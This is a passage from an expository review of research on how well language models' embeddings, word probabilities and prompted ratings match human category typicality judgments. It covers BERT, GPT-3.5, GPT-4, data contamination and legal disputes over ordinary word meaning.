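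Word2vec has only one vector for *orange*, which covers both the fruit and the colour. BERT, which Google released in 2018, produces a different vector each time a word occurs, depending on the rest of the sentence. Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) used this to separate word senses in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*. They collected BERT's vectors for each item and category word from Wikipedia sentences and grouped each word's vectors into clusters, which ideally correspond to senses. They then compared every item cluster with every category cluster and kept the highest cosine similarity. For *orange* and *fruit*, this should pick out the fruit sense of *orange*.

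When the researchers averaged all of a word's vectors, the mean correlation within categories was .428 with ratings by young British adults and .298 with Rosch's 1975 ratings. Clustering raised these figures to .473 and .386. The largest gain, about .2, was for tools, whose category word had the most senses. But categories whose items had more senses did not clearly gain more, so ambiguity may not explain the whole improvement.

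Renner and colleagues also scored typicality with WordNet, a hand-built network of word meanings, adjusting for how common the words are. This did about as well as BERT, and the sum of the two scores correlated at .547 with the young British ratings and .528 with Rosch's. Human ratings from different samples, collected decades apart, agreed with each other only somewhat better than that. On the items that the two studies shared, Rosch's ratings correlated at .656 with those of young British adults and at only .574 with those of older British adults.

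### The test of more than 40 models

The largest study of this kind is *From Tokens to Thoughts* by Chen Shani and colleagues (2025, revised for a machine-learning conference in 2026). They digitized and publicly released ratings from two of Rosch's studies (1973 and 1975) and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models, none newer than early 2025, ranging from word2vec to systems with about 70 billion parameters.

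Shani and colleagues first checked whether items from the same human category lie close together in the embeddings. They used k-means clustering, which starts with K provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats until the groups settle. They then compared the clusters with the human categories by their mutual information, which is how much an item's cluster reveals about its category:

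MI = Σ P(u, v) log [P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))].

P(u, v) is the share of items that are in both category u and cluster v, and P(u) and P(v) are the shares in each separately. Even random clusters reveal a little by luck, so adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the amount E expected by chance:

AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E).

H is the average entropy of the two groupings, which is what MI would equal if they were identical. An AMI of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means a match no better than chance. The models scored about 0.55, so their embeddings separate birds from vehicles and furniture fairly well, but far from perfectly.

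Shani and colleagues then correlated cosine similarity with human typicality. A model transforms each word's vector in a series of steps called layers, and they examined two of them. One was the input layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context. The other was the layer whose clusters best matched the human categories. For that layer, they put each word into the sentence "This is a [word]." The table gives some of the correlations.

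| Model (year) | Rosch 1973, input layer | Rosch 1975, input layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg, input layer | Rosch 1975, best clustering layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec (2013) | .44 | .35 | .44 | only one layer |
| CLIP's text half (2021) | .53 | .32 | .29 | .06 |
| BERT-large (2018) | .38 | .28 | .25 | .15 |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | .01 | .04 | −.03 | .04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters (2024) | .28 | .14 | .20 | .11 |
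| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters (2024) | .15 | .16 | .16 | .02 |
| Phi-2 (2023) | −.06 | .04 | .02 | .14 |

Most of the correlations were below .2. BERT's correlation of .38 came from the smallest set of ratings, in which even Gemma's .28 was not statistically significant. On the two larger sets, no model beat word2vec, which is far smaller and simpler than Llama.

Shani and colleagues conclude that encoders, which read a whole passage at once, reflect typicality better than decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. The results for BERT and CLIP's text encoder support this, as do those for the decoders Llama, Gemma and Phi. But RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, had correlations near zero.

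The paper also reports that the layers that best separate categories are worse at ordering their members by typicality. For example, BERT's correlation with the 1973 ratings fell from .38 in the input layer to −.12 in its best clustering layer. The full tables allow 90 such comparisons (30 models on three sets of ratings). The correlation was lower in the clustering layer in 54, higher in 33 and the same in three. On the 1975 ratings, it fell for 15 models and rose for 13. The trade-off is therefore a tendency, clearest in the models that had relatively high correlations to begin with.

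### Clusters are not category borders

Shani and colleagues describe the clustering result as broad agreement on category boundaries, but the method doesn't test whether an item falls outside a category. K-means puts every item on the list into exactly one cluster, however poorly it fits, and AMI measures only how well those clusters match the lists. Even people who deny that rice is a vegetable would agree that it is closer to carrots than to trucks and chairs, and that is enough for k-means to group it with the vegetables. A model could therefore get a perfect AMI whether or not its representations implied that rice or the tomato is a vegetable. The yes-or-no answers that McCloskey and Glucksberg collected could test where the boundaries lie, but the clustering analysis doesn't use them.

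The paper's broader claim is that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. It rests on a score that combines the complexity of a grouping with the spread of the items inside each group:

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/N) Σ n_c σ_c².

I(X; C) is the information that the grouping C keeps about which item is which, N is the number of items, and β sets the weight of the second term. n_c is the size of group c, and σ_c² is its variance, the average squared distance of its items from their centre. A lower L means a more efficient grouping. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the models' clusters gain statistical efficiency but lose nuance.

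However, k-means works by reducing this spread between embeddings, so its clusters have a built-in advantage over categories that people drew up for other reasons. The human categories' lower score is therefore weak evidence that models and people organize concepts differently. The low typicality correlations are more direct evidence of a difference, if cosine similarity to a category word is a fair measure of typicality.

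### Is the cosine a fair measure?

Pooling several categories can hide agreement within each of them. For example, a model might order three birds and three tools exactly as people do, with cosines of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 for the birds and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 for the tools. If people rate the birds 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5 and the tools 6, 4 and 2, the Spearman correlation is 1 within each category but only .71 across all six items. Shani and colleagues seem to have pooled categories, because they mark correlations as small as .084 on the 1975 ratings as significant, which would require more than 500 items. Pooling probably isn't the main problem, though, because word2vec scored .349 on the same ratings in their test and .338 in the test by Renner and colleagues, who averaged the correlations of separate categories.

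Another difficulty is that many models split words into fragments. *Penguin* might become two or three fragments, each with its own input vector, and the average of those vectors may have little to do with birds. The items averaged 1.65 fragments in BERT, 2.19 in Llama and 2.30 in RoBERTa, which may help explain why RoBERTa did much worse than BERT. Fragmentation cannot be the full explanation, because Gemma also averaged 1.65 and still had low correlations.

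Deeper layers can combine the fragments, but Shani and colleagues looked at only one deeper layer in each model, which they chose for its clusters, so typicality might be clearer in another. Renner and colleagues checked every layer of BERT and reported the best one, which somewhat favours the model.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* is also not entirely clear about what its correlations measure. Its main text compares each item with the category's name, but the captions of its result tables refer to the centre of a cluster. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items, so the scale was presumably reversed before the correlations were calculated.

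According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few of the numbers in each vector dominate cosine similarity in transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and Llama. Suppose that each of the four vectors in the earlier example had a third number, 50. The cosines would become 0.9996 for the robin, 0.996 for the chicken and 0.985 for the penguin. All three would be close to 1, and the chicken would now rank above the penguin, even though a number that is the same for every word carries no information about any of them. The new order happens to match people's, but such a change could just as easily move the order away from theirs.

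Subtracting the average vector from every vector removes a shared offset of this kind. It doesn't solve the more basic problem that *bird* is a word with its own uses, not a summary of birds. A sentence about a bird in the garden could be about a robin, but people seldom call a chicken on a plate a bird.

### Other measures and trained probes

In 2026, *Beyond a Bag of Features*, by Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, repeated the typicality test on the digitized ratings, one category at a time. It mainly used a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Cosine similarity again reflected typicality poorly, which is further evidence that pooling did not cause the earlier poor result.

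They also tried a measure they expected to be closer to human thinking. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's internal state into a short list of active features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers scored the similarity of two words as the number of features active for both, divided by the number active for either. If *robin* activates 40 features and *bird* 50, and they share 30, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. In most categories, the correlation between this score and human typicality was close to zero.

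This may reflect the measure more than the model. When Bolik and colleagues added an adjective to a noun, as in *yellow shovel*, some of the features active for the noun alone switched off, even though a yellow shovel is just as much a shovel as any other. A score that drops for this reason is unlikely to track typicality.

Theoretical work suggests that typicality can be measured without the category word. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses simplified networks that learn the properties of objects. As such a network learns, it develops an axis for each major distinction among the objects, such as birds against fish, and the paper defines an object's typicality as its position on that axis. A robin could then be a highly typical bird for the network even if the vector for the word *bird* pointed in a different direction.

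Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, took a similar approach to moral categories such as harm, care and betrayal, in 23 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. After subtracting the average vector, they built a prototype for each category by averaging the vectors of its most typical actions. They then measured how close every other action was to the prototype. If a model's representations match human typicality, killing should be closer to the harm prototype than a slap is. Even in the best layer for each model and category, the correlation between closeness to the prototype and human typicality averaged only .37 and never exceeded .55.

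They also trained linear probes, which find the weighted sum of a model's internal numbers that best predicts the human scores. A probe can find a typicality axis in any direction, as long as the axis is a straight line. The best probe accounted for 26% of the variation in human scores for new actions across all ten categories, and 34% (a correlation of about .58) for care and harm.

These results make it harder to attribute all the weak correlations to the category word. But the human scores were much rougher than Rosch's averages, because Li and colleagues used only actions that a single person had judged. Some of the variation must be noise that no model could predict. The probes also had to identify which moral category applied to an action as well as how typical it was, so their accuracy doesn't measure typicality alone. Nobody in these studies trained a comparable probe on ratings of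 birds, vegetables and furniture, which would be a more direct test.

There is good evidence that single words are a poor way to find out what a model represents. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose correlations in the table are .16 or lower. They gave it definitions instead of words, which avoids the ambiguity of words like *bat*. After a series of examples that paired a definition with the right word, the model read a new definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the researchers recorded its internal state as it was about to produce *moon*.

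When Xu and colleagues assigned each of these vectors to the category with the nearest prototype, the assignments matched the human category 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for an older set of word vectors. The vectors also captured differences of degree within categories. People had rated category members on features such as an animal's speed or size. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation between these ratings and predictions from the vectors was .82.

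A model might encode animals' speed and size without weighting them as people do when they judge typicality (how good an example of an animal something is). The vectors also fell short of matching human judgments of overall similarity. On a task of picking the odd one out of three objects, they agreed with human choices 52% of the time. The noise ceiling, the best any model could do given how much people differ, was 68%. Agreement was lowest where people had relied on colour or texture.

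Vectors that predict how people rank animals by speed and size contain graded, human-like information that the cosine between *robin* and *bird* can miss. Xu and colleagues caution that a model does not necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text. The embeddings might therefore contain a typicality gradient that does not affect the model's answers, and a weak gradient does not rule out human-like answers.

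## Typicality in the answers and word probabilities of language models

A model's answers may order birds the way people do even if its vectors do not. Researchers have tested this by measuring the probability that the model gives to *bird* after the words "A robin is a", or by asking it for a numerical rating of how typical a robin is. Word probabilities from the models of 2018 to 2020 agreed modestly with people's typicality ratings. Ratings from later chatbots agreed better, and one chatbot's ratings matched the human average almost as well as a typical participant's did.

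### What the two measures control for

The birds a model names after "A typical bird is a" would depend partly on how often people write about each bird for any reason, although this prompt may seem a more natural test. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "A chicken is a", of which 100 continue with *bird*, and 100 that begin "A robin is a", of which 40 continue with *bird*. A model that learned these proportions would give *bird* a probability of 0.1 after the first opening and 0.4 after the second. If it worked backwards from *bird*, however, it would favor the chicken, because 100 of the sentences that continue with *bird* are about chickens and only 40 are about robins.

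Bayes' theorem connects the two directions:

P(bird | robin) = P(bird) × P(robin | bird) / P(robin).

P(bird) is the same for every item in the category, so it cannot affect their order. Dividing by P(robin) removes the advantage of being a common word. According to *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021), scoring only the category word also means that it doesn't matter whether the item follows *a* or *an*, or how the model splits the item's name into fragments. The model RoBERTa, for example, splits *ostrich* into *ostr* and *ich*, and *ich* is so predictable after *ostr* that it would inflate the ostrich's score if the item's name were scored.

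Word frequency can still affect the results. A model is trained on fewer sentences about a rare bird, so its probabilities for that bird may be less reliable. People also tend to find familiar things more typical. In *Penguins don't fly*, a study of picture naming in people with aphasia, more typical items tended to be more familiar (a correlation of .37, ignoring the sign) and to have more frequent names (.27). Name frequency therefore explains only about 7% of the variation in typicality, so it could not produce close agreement between a model and people on its own, but it could contribute to weak agreement.

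Word probabilities also reflect what people bother to write, and few writers need to tell readers that a robin is a bird. The probability of *bird* depends on the other possible next words too. After "A penguin is a", a model might give *flightless* a high probability, which would lower the probability of *bird* even if the model treated penguins as good examples of birds.

When a model is prompted for a typicality rating, it answers the same question as the human participants, so researchers don't have to assume that a probable sentence describes a typical member. But the rating can depend on the wording of the question, the scale and the rest of the conversation. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, warn that when a researcher submits a whole list of words at once, earlier ratings can influence later ones. They suggest submitting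 the list in two different orders and suspecting such an influence if the two sets of ratings correlate below about .96. Word frequency can affect prompted ratings too, if a model gives higher ratings to words that appeared more often in its training data.

### Word probabilities in early models

Misra and colleagues measured the probability that language models assigned to the category word after each of 565 items from Rosch's ten categories. The models were released between 2018 and 2020 and included BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Across all the categories together, the Spearman correlations between these probabilities and Rosch's typicality ratings ranged from .24 to .41. Every model assigned the category word a higher average probability after the more typical half of the items than after the less typical half, but the gap was smaller than in the human ratings when both were put on a scale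 from 0 to 1.

They also tested a much simpler system that used counts from Wikipedia to predict each word from at most the four words before it. "A robin is a bird" has exactly five words, so this system could rely on how often that exact sequence occurred. Its correlation was the lowest, but close to those of several neural models, including compressed versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Much of the agreement between those models and people may therefore have come from short, familiar strings of words.

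A second test used induction, since people generalize more readily from typical members than from atypical ones. The researchers gave the models a sentence such as "Robins can dax", where *dax* is a nonsense word, and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". If typicality affects a model as it affects people, that probability should be higher after a sentence about robins than after one about penguins. The 12,180 pairs of sentences used made-up properties so that the models could not simply recall a fact about birds.

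However, a model might give "All birds can dax" a high probability only because it tends to repeat phrases such as "can dax". To estimate this tendency, Misra and colleagues measured the probability of the same claim about an unrelated category, such as fruit. They also shuffled the words of the first sentence to see how much the model was reacting to individual words instead of the statement. These two controls accounted for 43% of the variation in the original scores. After the researchers subtracted the effects of the controls, the correlations with human typicality were between .27 and .45. This test could not include the word-counting system, because the item was too far back to affect that system's probabilities.

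Misra and colleagues concluded that exposure to text alone is not enough to acquire human-like knowledge of typicality, but one of their results suggests that the limit might lie in the models rather than the text. In the test with "A robin is a", larger models agreed more closely with people in every model family except ALBERT. In the induction test, though, size made almost no difference.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the test of category words on populations of models, because a single model, like a single participant in a psychology experiment, may be unusual. They made 50 variants of each model by randomly switching off a tenth of its artificial neurons. The overall correlations with typicality were weaker in these populations than in the intact models, so Misra and colleagues' figures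 were probably somewhat too high. Most categories still showed a reliable correlation, but three of the nine models showed none for tools, and one of those three also showed none for vegetables.

Roberts and colleagues also checked whether word frequency affected the results. In BERT's training text, typical items were no more frequent than atypical ones, and the probabilities BERT gave to the category word were almost unrelated to the item's frequency (a correlation of −.08). Scoring only the category word seems to have limited the effect of item frequency fairly well.

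BERT's probabilities followed human typicality more closely in categories whose items were common in the training text. Across the ten categories, the correlation between average item frequency and the strength of the typicality effect was .70. It rose to .98 without tools and toys, but the researchers removed these two because they did not fit the trend, so .70 is the safer figure. A model may need a lot of training text about a category to learn which members are typical.

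### Kinds of dog and kinds of glass

Most typicality research concerns broad categories such as *bird*. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied narrower ones. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list examples of 187 everyday concepts, such as kinds of dog or kinds of drinking glass. They scored each example's availability, which is higher when more people name the example and when they name it earlier. For each concept, they then tested whether the most or the least available example was more predictable to a model in a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y".

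Their measure was perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)].

Here n is the number of words or fragments in the sentence, and wₖ is the one in position k. If a model gave each of four words a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave each a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10.

The largest model tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 2024, preferred the more available example for about 63% of the concepts, where guessing would give 50%. It did better when the two examples differed more in availability (70% for the largest differences and 59% for the smallest). Several smaller models were close to chance.

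These results are harder to interpret than Misra and colleagues' correlations. Perplexity covers the whole sentence, including the name of the example, so a common name can lower it whether or not the example is typical. In Uyeda and Mandler's norms, typicality was only loosely related to how often people produced an item.

When Pedrotti and colleagues asked the models to list examples, the lists had little in common with people's. The best model, Mistral's NeMo, matched 24% of the five most available human examples. Some mismatches were reasonable, such as a beagle where Italians were more likely to name a dachshund. Others were invented, such as the "white Scotch fir" that Llama listed after several real firs. But Llama also listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while the Italian participants named five. A model can therefore list far more members of a category than people do and still differ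 from them in which ones it produces first.

### GPT-3.5 as a participant

The most detailed comparison of prompted ratings is by Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*. They treated ChatGPT as an ordinary participant to find out whether dishonest participants or researchers could use it to fake typicality data. They used the 13 February 2023 version, which ran on GPT-3.5.

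Heyman and Heyman took their human ratings from two sets of norms. In the Dutch norms, 28 psychology students had rated the items in each of 15 categories from 1 to 20. In the English norms, 54 younger and 54 older adults had rated the items in 11 categories from 1 to 7. For each category, the researchers gave ChatGPT the scale and the full list of items in a single prompt, using the English translations supplied with the norms for the Dutch items. They repeated everything a few days later in new conversations.

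ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at .58 for the Dutch norms, .64 for the younger English speakers and .60 for the older ones. Word vectors and BERT had done worse on the same norms, averaging .37 on the Dutch ratings and .55 on the younger English speakers' ratings, even though the researchers in those studies could choose their best-performing method after seeing the results. The table gives the eight categories that appear in both sets of norms.

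| Category | Dutch norms | Younger English speakers | Older English speakers | Retest, Dutch list | Retest, English list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | .19 | .42 | .46 | .69 | .76 |
| Vegetables | .23 | .64 | .56 | .91 | .70 |
| Tools | .31 | .57 | .66 | .82 | .81 |
| Insects | .43 | .66 | .61 | .79 | .88 |
| Clothing | .48 | .67 | .61 | .91 | .85 |
| Vehicles | .79 | .74 | .68 | .92 | .85 |
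| Fruit | .85 | .61 | .49 | .94 | .90 |
| Musical instruments | .92 | .73 | .76 | .95 | .92 |
| Average of all categories in the norms | .58 | .64 | .60 | .86 | .84 |

The retest columns show how closely ChatGPT's ratings on the two occasions agreed, with an average of about .85. In an earlier study by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, people's ratings correlated at about .92 when they repeated the task an hour later, .87 after a day and .80 after one to four weeks. ChatGPT was therefore about as consistent as a person tested on consecutive days.

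Inconsistent ratings cannot correlate highly with anything, so inconsistency might explain some of ChatGPT's poor results. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without this random variation:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the model's ratings × reliability of the human averages).

If the human averages have a reliability of .97, as Stoinski and colleagues found for their own norms, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only from .19 to .23 for the Dutch birds and from .23 to .24 for the Dutch vegetables. ChatGPT gave nearly the same vegetable ratings both times, but they agreed only weakly with those of Dutch speakers.

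### Does translation explain the differences?

Translation is an obvious possible explanation for the vegetable results, where the correlation was .23 with the Dutch norms and .64 with the younger English speakers. A Dutch word and its English translation may not bring quite the same thing to mind. Sometimes two Dutch items had the same English translation, and ChatGPT often rated the word only once, so the researchers used that rating for both. But Heyman and Heyman point out that translation might have helped, because ChatGPT generally worked better in English than in other languages.

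The results in the table don't fit a general translation problem, which should have lowered agreement with the Dutch norms in every category. ChatGPT matched the Dutch norms better than the English norms for fruit, musical instruments and vehicles. For birds, its correlations with all three groups were among its lowest. The two sets of norms also differed in their items and rating scales, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

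The typical vegetables may instead differ between countries, because people eat different ones. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, compared how often speakers of English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese named members of eight categories. The median correlation between two languages was .145 for vegetables, compared with .77 for vehicles and .785 for sports. If Dutch and English speakers differ as much, a model that had learned the English ordering would match the Dutch one poorly. Heyman and Heyman did not tell ChatGPT in their prompt that the human raters spoke Dutch.

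This explanation has a weakness too, since the median correlation between languages was also modest for fruit (.42) and musical instruments (.41), the two categories in which ChatGPT agreed best with the Dutch norms. The figure of .145 is uncertain because only ten vegetables appeared in the norms of all five languages.

### How good is a correlation of .6?

Individual people's ratings also differ from the group average. Heyman and Heyman pooled ChatGPT's ratings with those of the 28 Dutch-speaking students and correlated each participant's ratings, including ChatGPT's, with the pooled average. ChatGPT's correlation was the lowest of all for birds and the highest for musical instruments. Across all the categories it was slightly below the average student's, so a routine check for careless or fake participants would have failed to flag ChatGPT in nearly every category.

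Rosch's data show how far one person can be from a very stable average. When n people rate the same items and any two of them correlate at ρ, the reliability R of their average is

R = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Each half of Rosch's sample had about 104 students, and the two halves correlated at .97 or higher. A correlation of .97 between halves of that size implies an average correlation of only about .24 between two students. One student's ratings would then correlate with the average of a very large group at √.24, or about .49. This is a minimum, since the halves correlated more highly in some categories, but a correlation of about .6 can be quite respectable for one participant.

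The standard should be higher if the aim is to replace a whole human sample. Conde and colleagues regard correlations below about .7 as too low for a model to replace human data, and recommend using the correlation between different human samples as the target.

*Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space* (Starr, Winship and van Schijndel, 2026) offers such a target. In the study, 25 English speakers saw words from eight of Rosch's categories on a screen, ten at a time, and dragged more typical examples closer to the category's name. The average distances correlated at .78 with the ratings Rosch published in 1975, despite the small sample, the different task and 51 years of changes in what people wear and drive. The new ratings in *Penguins don't fly* correlated about as well with two older sets, at .80 and .84.

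GPT-3.5's averages of .58 to .64 are lower than those figures. But human samples do not always agree so well. Rosch's ratings correlated with those of the same younger and older English speakers at only .656 and .574, compared with .64 and .60 for GPT-3.5. The sets of items differed, but GPT-3.5 seems to have predicted British adults' ratings about as well as American students' ratings from the 1970s did.

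### GPT-4 and later models

Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4*, asked for typicality ratings of whole texts. For instance, they gave GPT-4 a book's description and asked how typical the book was of the mystery genre, on a scale from 0 to 100. Around ten people had rated each description on the same scale. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at .90 for mystery and .91 for romance. The correlations were .81 and .87 for GPT-3.5, and −.06 and −.27 for a small version of GPT-3, so the ability to give sensible ratings appeared within a few years.

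Correlations of .9 are less impressive than they look because half of the books in each test were outside the genre, so a model can score well just by rating detective stories high and cookbooks low. GPT-4's correlation was .69 among the mystery books alone and .66 among the romance books alone. These lower figures better show whether GPT-4 and people order the members of a category in the same way. They are only slightly above GPT-3.5's averages of .58 to .64 for ordinary category members, although a book description gives a model much more information than a single word does.

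Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on ordinary category members in five languages. They told it to answer as a 35-year-old from the relevant country and to rate each item's typicality from 1 to 10. They then averaged ten answers per item. The ratings correlated with the human data at .74 in French, .69 in English, .46 in German, .44 in Spanish and .17 in Portuguese. Agreement was generally high for animals and low for vegetables, professions and vehicles.

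Differences in the amount of training text do not explain this order. By one estimate, the text used to train the closely related GPT-4o was 28% English but only 2.9% French, and it contained more Portuguese (2.3%) than German (1.8%). The quality of the human data probably matters more, since the Portuguese participants were children as young as three.

The human data in this study recorded how often people named each item, not how typical they judged it to be. GPT-4o-mini's typicality ratings predicted what English speakers would name (.69) better than Uyeda and Mandler's human ratings had predicted what people named in their categories (.546). The two studies used different categories and calculations, so the gap may mean little. But we would also expect such a gap if a model's typicality rating for a fruit depended more than a person's on how readily the fruit comes up in conversation.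 Word frequency could also affect prompted ratings in this way.

GPT-4o-mini appears to be the newest model with published typicality ratings for ordinary category members, but it is several generations behind the models of late 2026. Related tests cover newer models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category and compared their answers with the first answers American students gave around 2004. When asked for a tree, 95% of the models answered "oak", compared with 31% of the students. About 14% of the students gave "orange" as their first fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange".

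The models mostly chose answers that some people also gave, and they often chose the most popular one. If every model gave its likeliest answer, nearly all of them could choose an item that 31% of people named first, so their near-unanimity doesn't mean that the oak is more typical for them than for people. A test that records one answer per model can therefore identify the most typical member of a category but gives little information about how typical the other members are.

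The newest model to take any test of typicality seems to be OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested on events instead of category members. The study measured how well models and people agree about which events are typical in a given situation, using kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 did best of the models when it reasoned step by step before answering, but it scored only .43 for typical events and .51 for atypical ones. Judging events requires knowledge of everyday routines, so these scores do not measure how well GPT-5.4 would rank birds or vegetables. Still, given these scores, we cannot safely assume that a much more capable model has a nearly human sense of what is typical.

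### Could the models have memorized the norms?

Rosch's ratings have been in print since 1975, and a model trained on text that includes them could reproduce the human typicality gradient without having learned it from how people write about birds and fruit. Conde and colleagues call this problem data contamination and note that outsiders cannot rule it out for commercial models, or for models whose developers publish the trained network but not the training text. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on the norms they used.

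Models have memorized other published test material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score the answers and adjust their own answers to reach a target score. But popular questionnaires appear in many places, and a table of average typicality ratings for several hundred words is much more obscure. Such ratings became easier to find in 2025, when *From Tokens to Thoughts* released Rosch's ratings and McCloskey and Glucksberg's as data files. The training data of any later model could include them.

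GPT-3.5 clearly did not recall whole sets of norms. If it had, its correlations would have been close to 1, instead of .19 for the Dutch birds and .23 for the Dutch vegetables. Partial recall is harder to exclude. Suppose that a model remembers the exact human average for a share f of the items and judges the rest for itself, with a correlation of r₀. If the remembered and unremembered items have the same average and spread, the overall correlation is

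r = f + (1 − f)r₀.

With r₀ = .5, memorization of only 28% of the items would be enough to produce a correlation of .64. A moderate correlation is therefore compatible with a fair amount of memorization.

Better evidence comes from material that cannot have been in a model's training text. Le Mens and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 900 tweets that members of the US Congress had posted between January and May 2023, and asked how typical each was of the Democratic or the Republican Party. GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, but its ratings still correlated with people's at .85 for the Democrats and .78 for the Republicans. Within one party's tweets, the correlations ranged from .42 to .81. GPT-4 must have based its ratings on general information about the parties, since its training text could not have included ratings of these tweets.

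Pedrotti and colleagues had a similar safeguard, because they had not released their Italian data when they tested the models. Llama's 63% success rate cannot have come from memorizing those data, and it is too far above chance to be luck, but it is a weak result on an unusual task. Neither study shows how much of the agreement on Rosch's birds and vegetables would remain if a model had never read any norms.

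A model could also learn about typicality from text that contains no ratings. Textbooks and articles on the psychology of concepts often use the robin as an example of a typical bird and the penguin as an atypical one, and Gupta and colleagues put that example in their prompt. A model that ranks the robin first might be repeating the textbooks. Such examples can't explain good performance on long lists, though, because textbooks rarely discuss whether a clarinet is a more typical musical instrument than a tuba.

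To test whether a model has memorized published typicality ratings, researchers would need to collect ratings for items that no published norms include, keep them private until they had tested the model, and compare how well it agrees with people on those items and on equally familiar items from the old lists. If the model did clearly worse on the new items, memorization would be the likely reason. New ratings of Rosch's own items would not settle the question, because new participants largely reproduce the old order, and so would a model that had memorized it.

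## Models and people on contested membership: vehicles and insurance terms

A model could agree closely with people on typicality and still differ from them on which cases are contested. To test this, researchers have to ask the model whether doubtful items belong to a category and compare its answers with the share of people who say yes. Much of this work comes from legal scholars, because judges often have to decide whether a word covers a borderline item, and some have begun to ask chatbots for help.

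### From tomatoes to trampolines

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893*, merchants tried to bring tomatoes into New York without paying a 10% tax on vegetables, arguing that tomatoes are fruit. In the resulting case, *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, like cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But it had no evidence that traders used *fruit* and *vegetable* in a special sense, so it gave the words their ordinary meaning. The Court concluded that tomatoes are vegetables in common language because people eat them with the main part of dinner and not as dessert.

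The judges relied on their own knowledge of English rather than asking anyone what the words meant, and they used dictionaries only as aids to memory. Later research partly supports them. Uyeda and Mandler's students rated the tomato a better example of a vegetable than of a fruit, but they disagreed about it more than about any other vegetable on the list.

A similar question reached a federal appeals court in 2024. James Snell, a landscaper, was sued for negligence over a ground-level trampoline he had installed in a client's backyard. As Judge Branch (2024) recounts in the court's opinion, Snell's insurer refused to defend him, and a lower court agreed with the insurer that the accident did not arise from "landscaping". Another judge on the case, Kevin Newsom, described in a separate opinion how he had asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning. LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom’s Arresting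 Candor in a Momentous Opinion* praises the chatbots' answers but notes that almost all of this discussion was dictum, meaning the court's decision did not depend on it.

Newsom reasoned that these models should be able to predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from all kinds of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes this reasoning at length. Although a wrong answer in this setting could lead someone to lose a lawsuit, the reasoning is close to the claim that models trained on human text acquire human concepts.

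Legal disputes test that claim well because people rarely go to court over clear category members. The law's standard, which refers to what ordinary speakers would say, also resembles a membership proportion. The legal scholar Martinez gave 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people the disputed words from 180 court cases. In a typical dispute, about three-quarters of participants agreed on one reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in four cases out of five.

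### Is a canoe a vehicle?

In 1958 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. In 2020 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published a survey that asked Americans whether each of 25 objects is a vehicle. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) consider the survey the best existing evidence on the question and use it to test a language model.

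Of the 2,835 people usually reported as taking part in this survey, almost certainly only 73 answered the question about vehicles. Tobia divided them among ten words, including *weapon*, *furniture* and *clothing*, and among four ways of judging each word, only one of which was the plain question. That leaves about 71 people for each combination. The figure of 73 can be inferred from the 25 percentages for vehicles, which are all multiples of 1/73.

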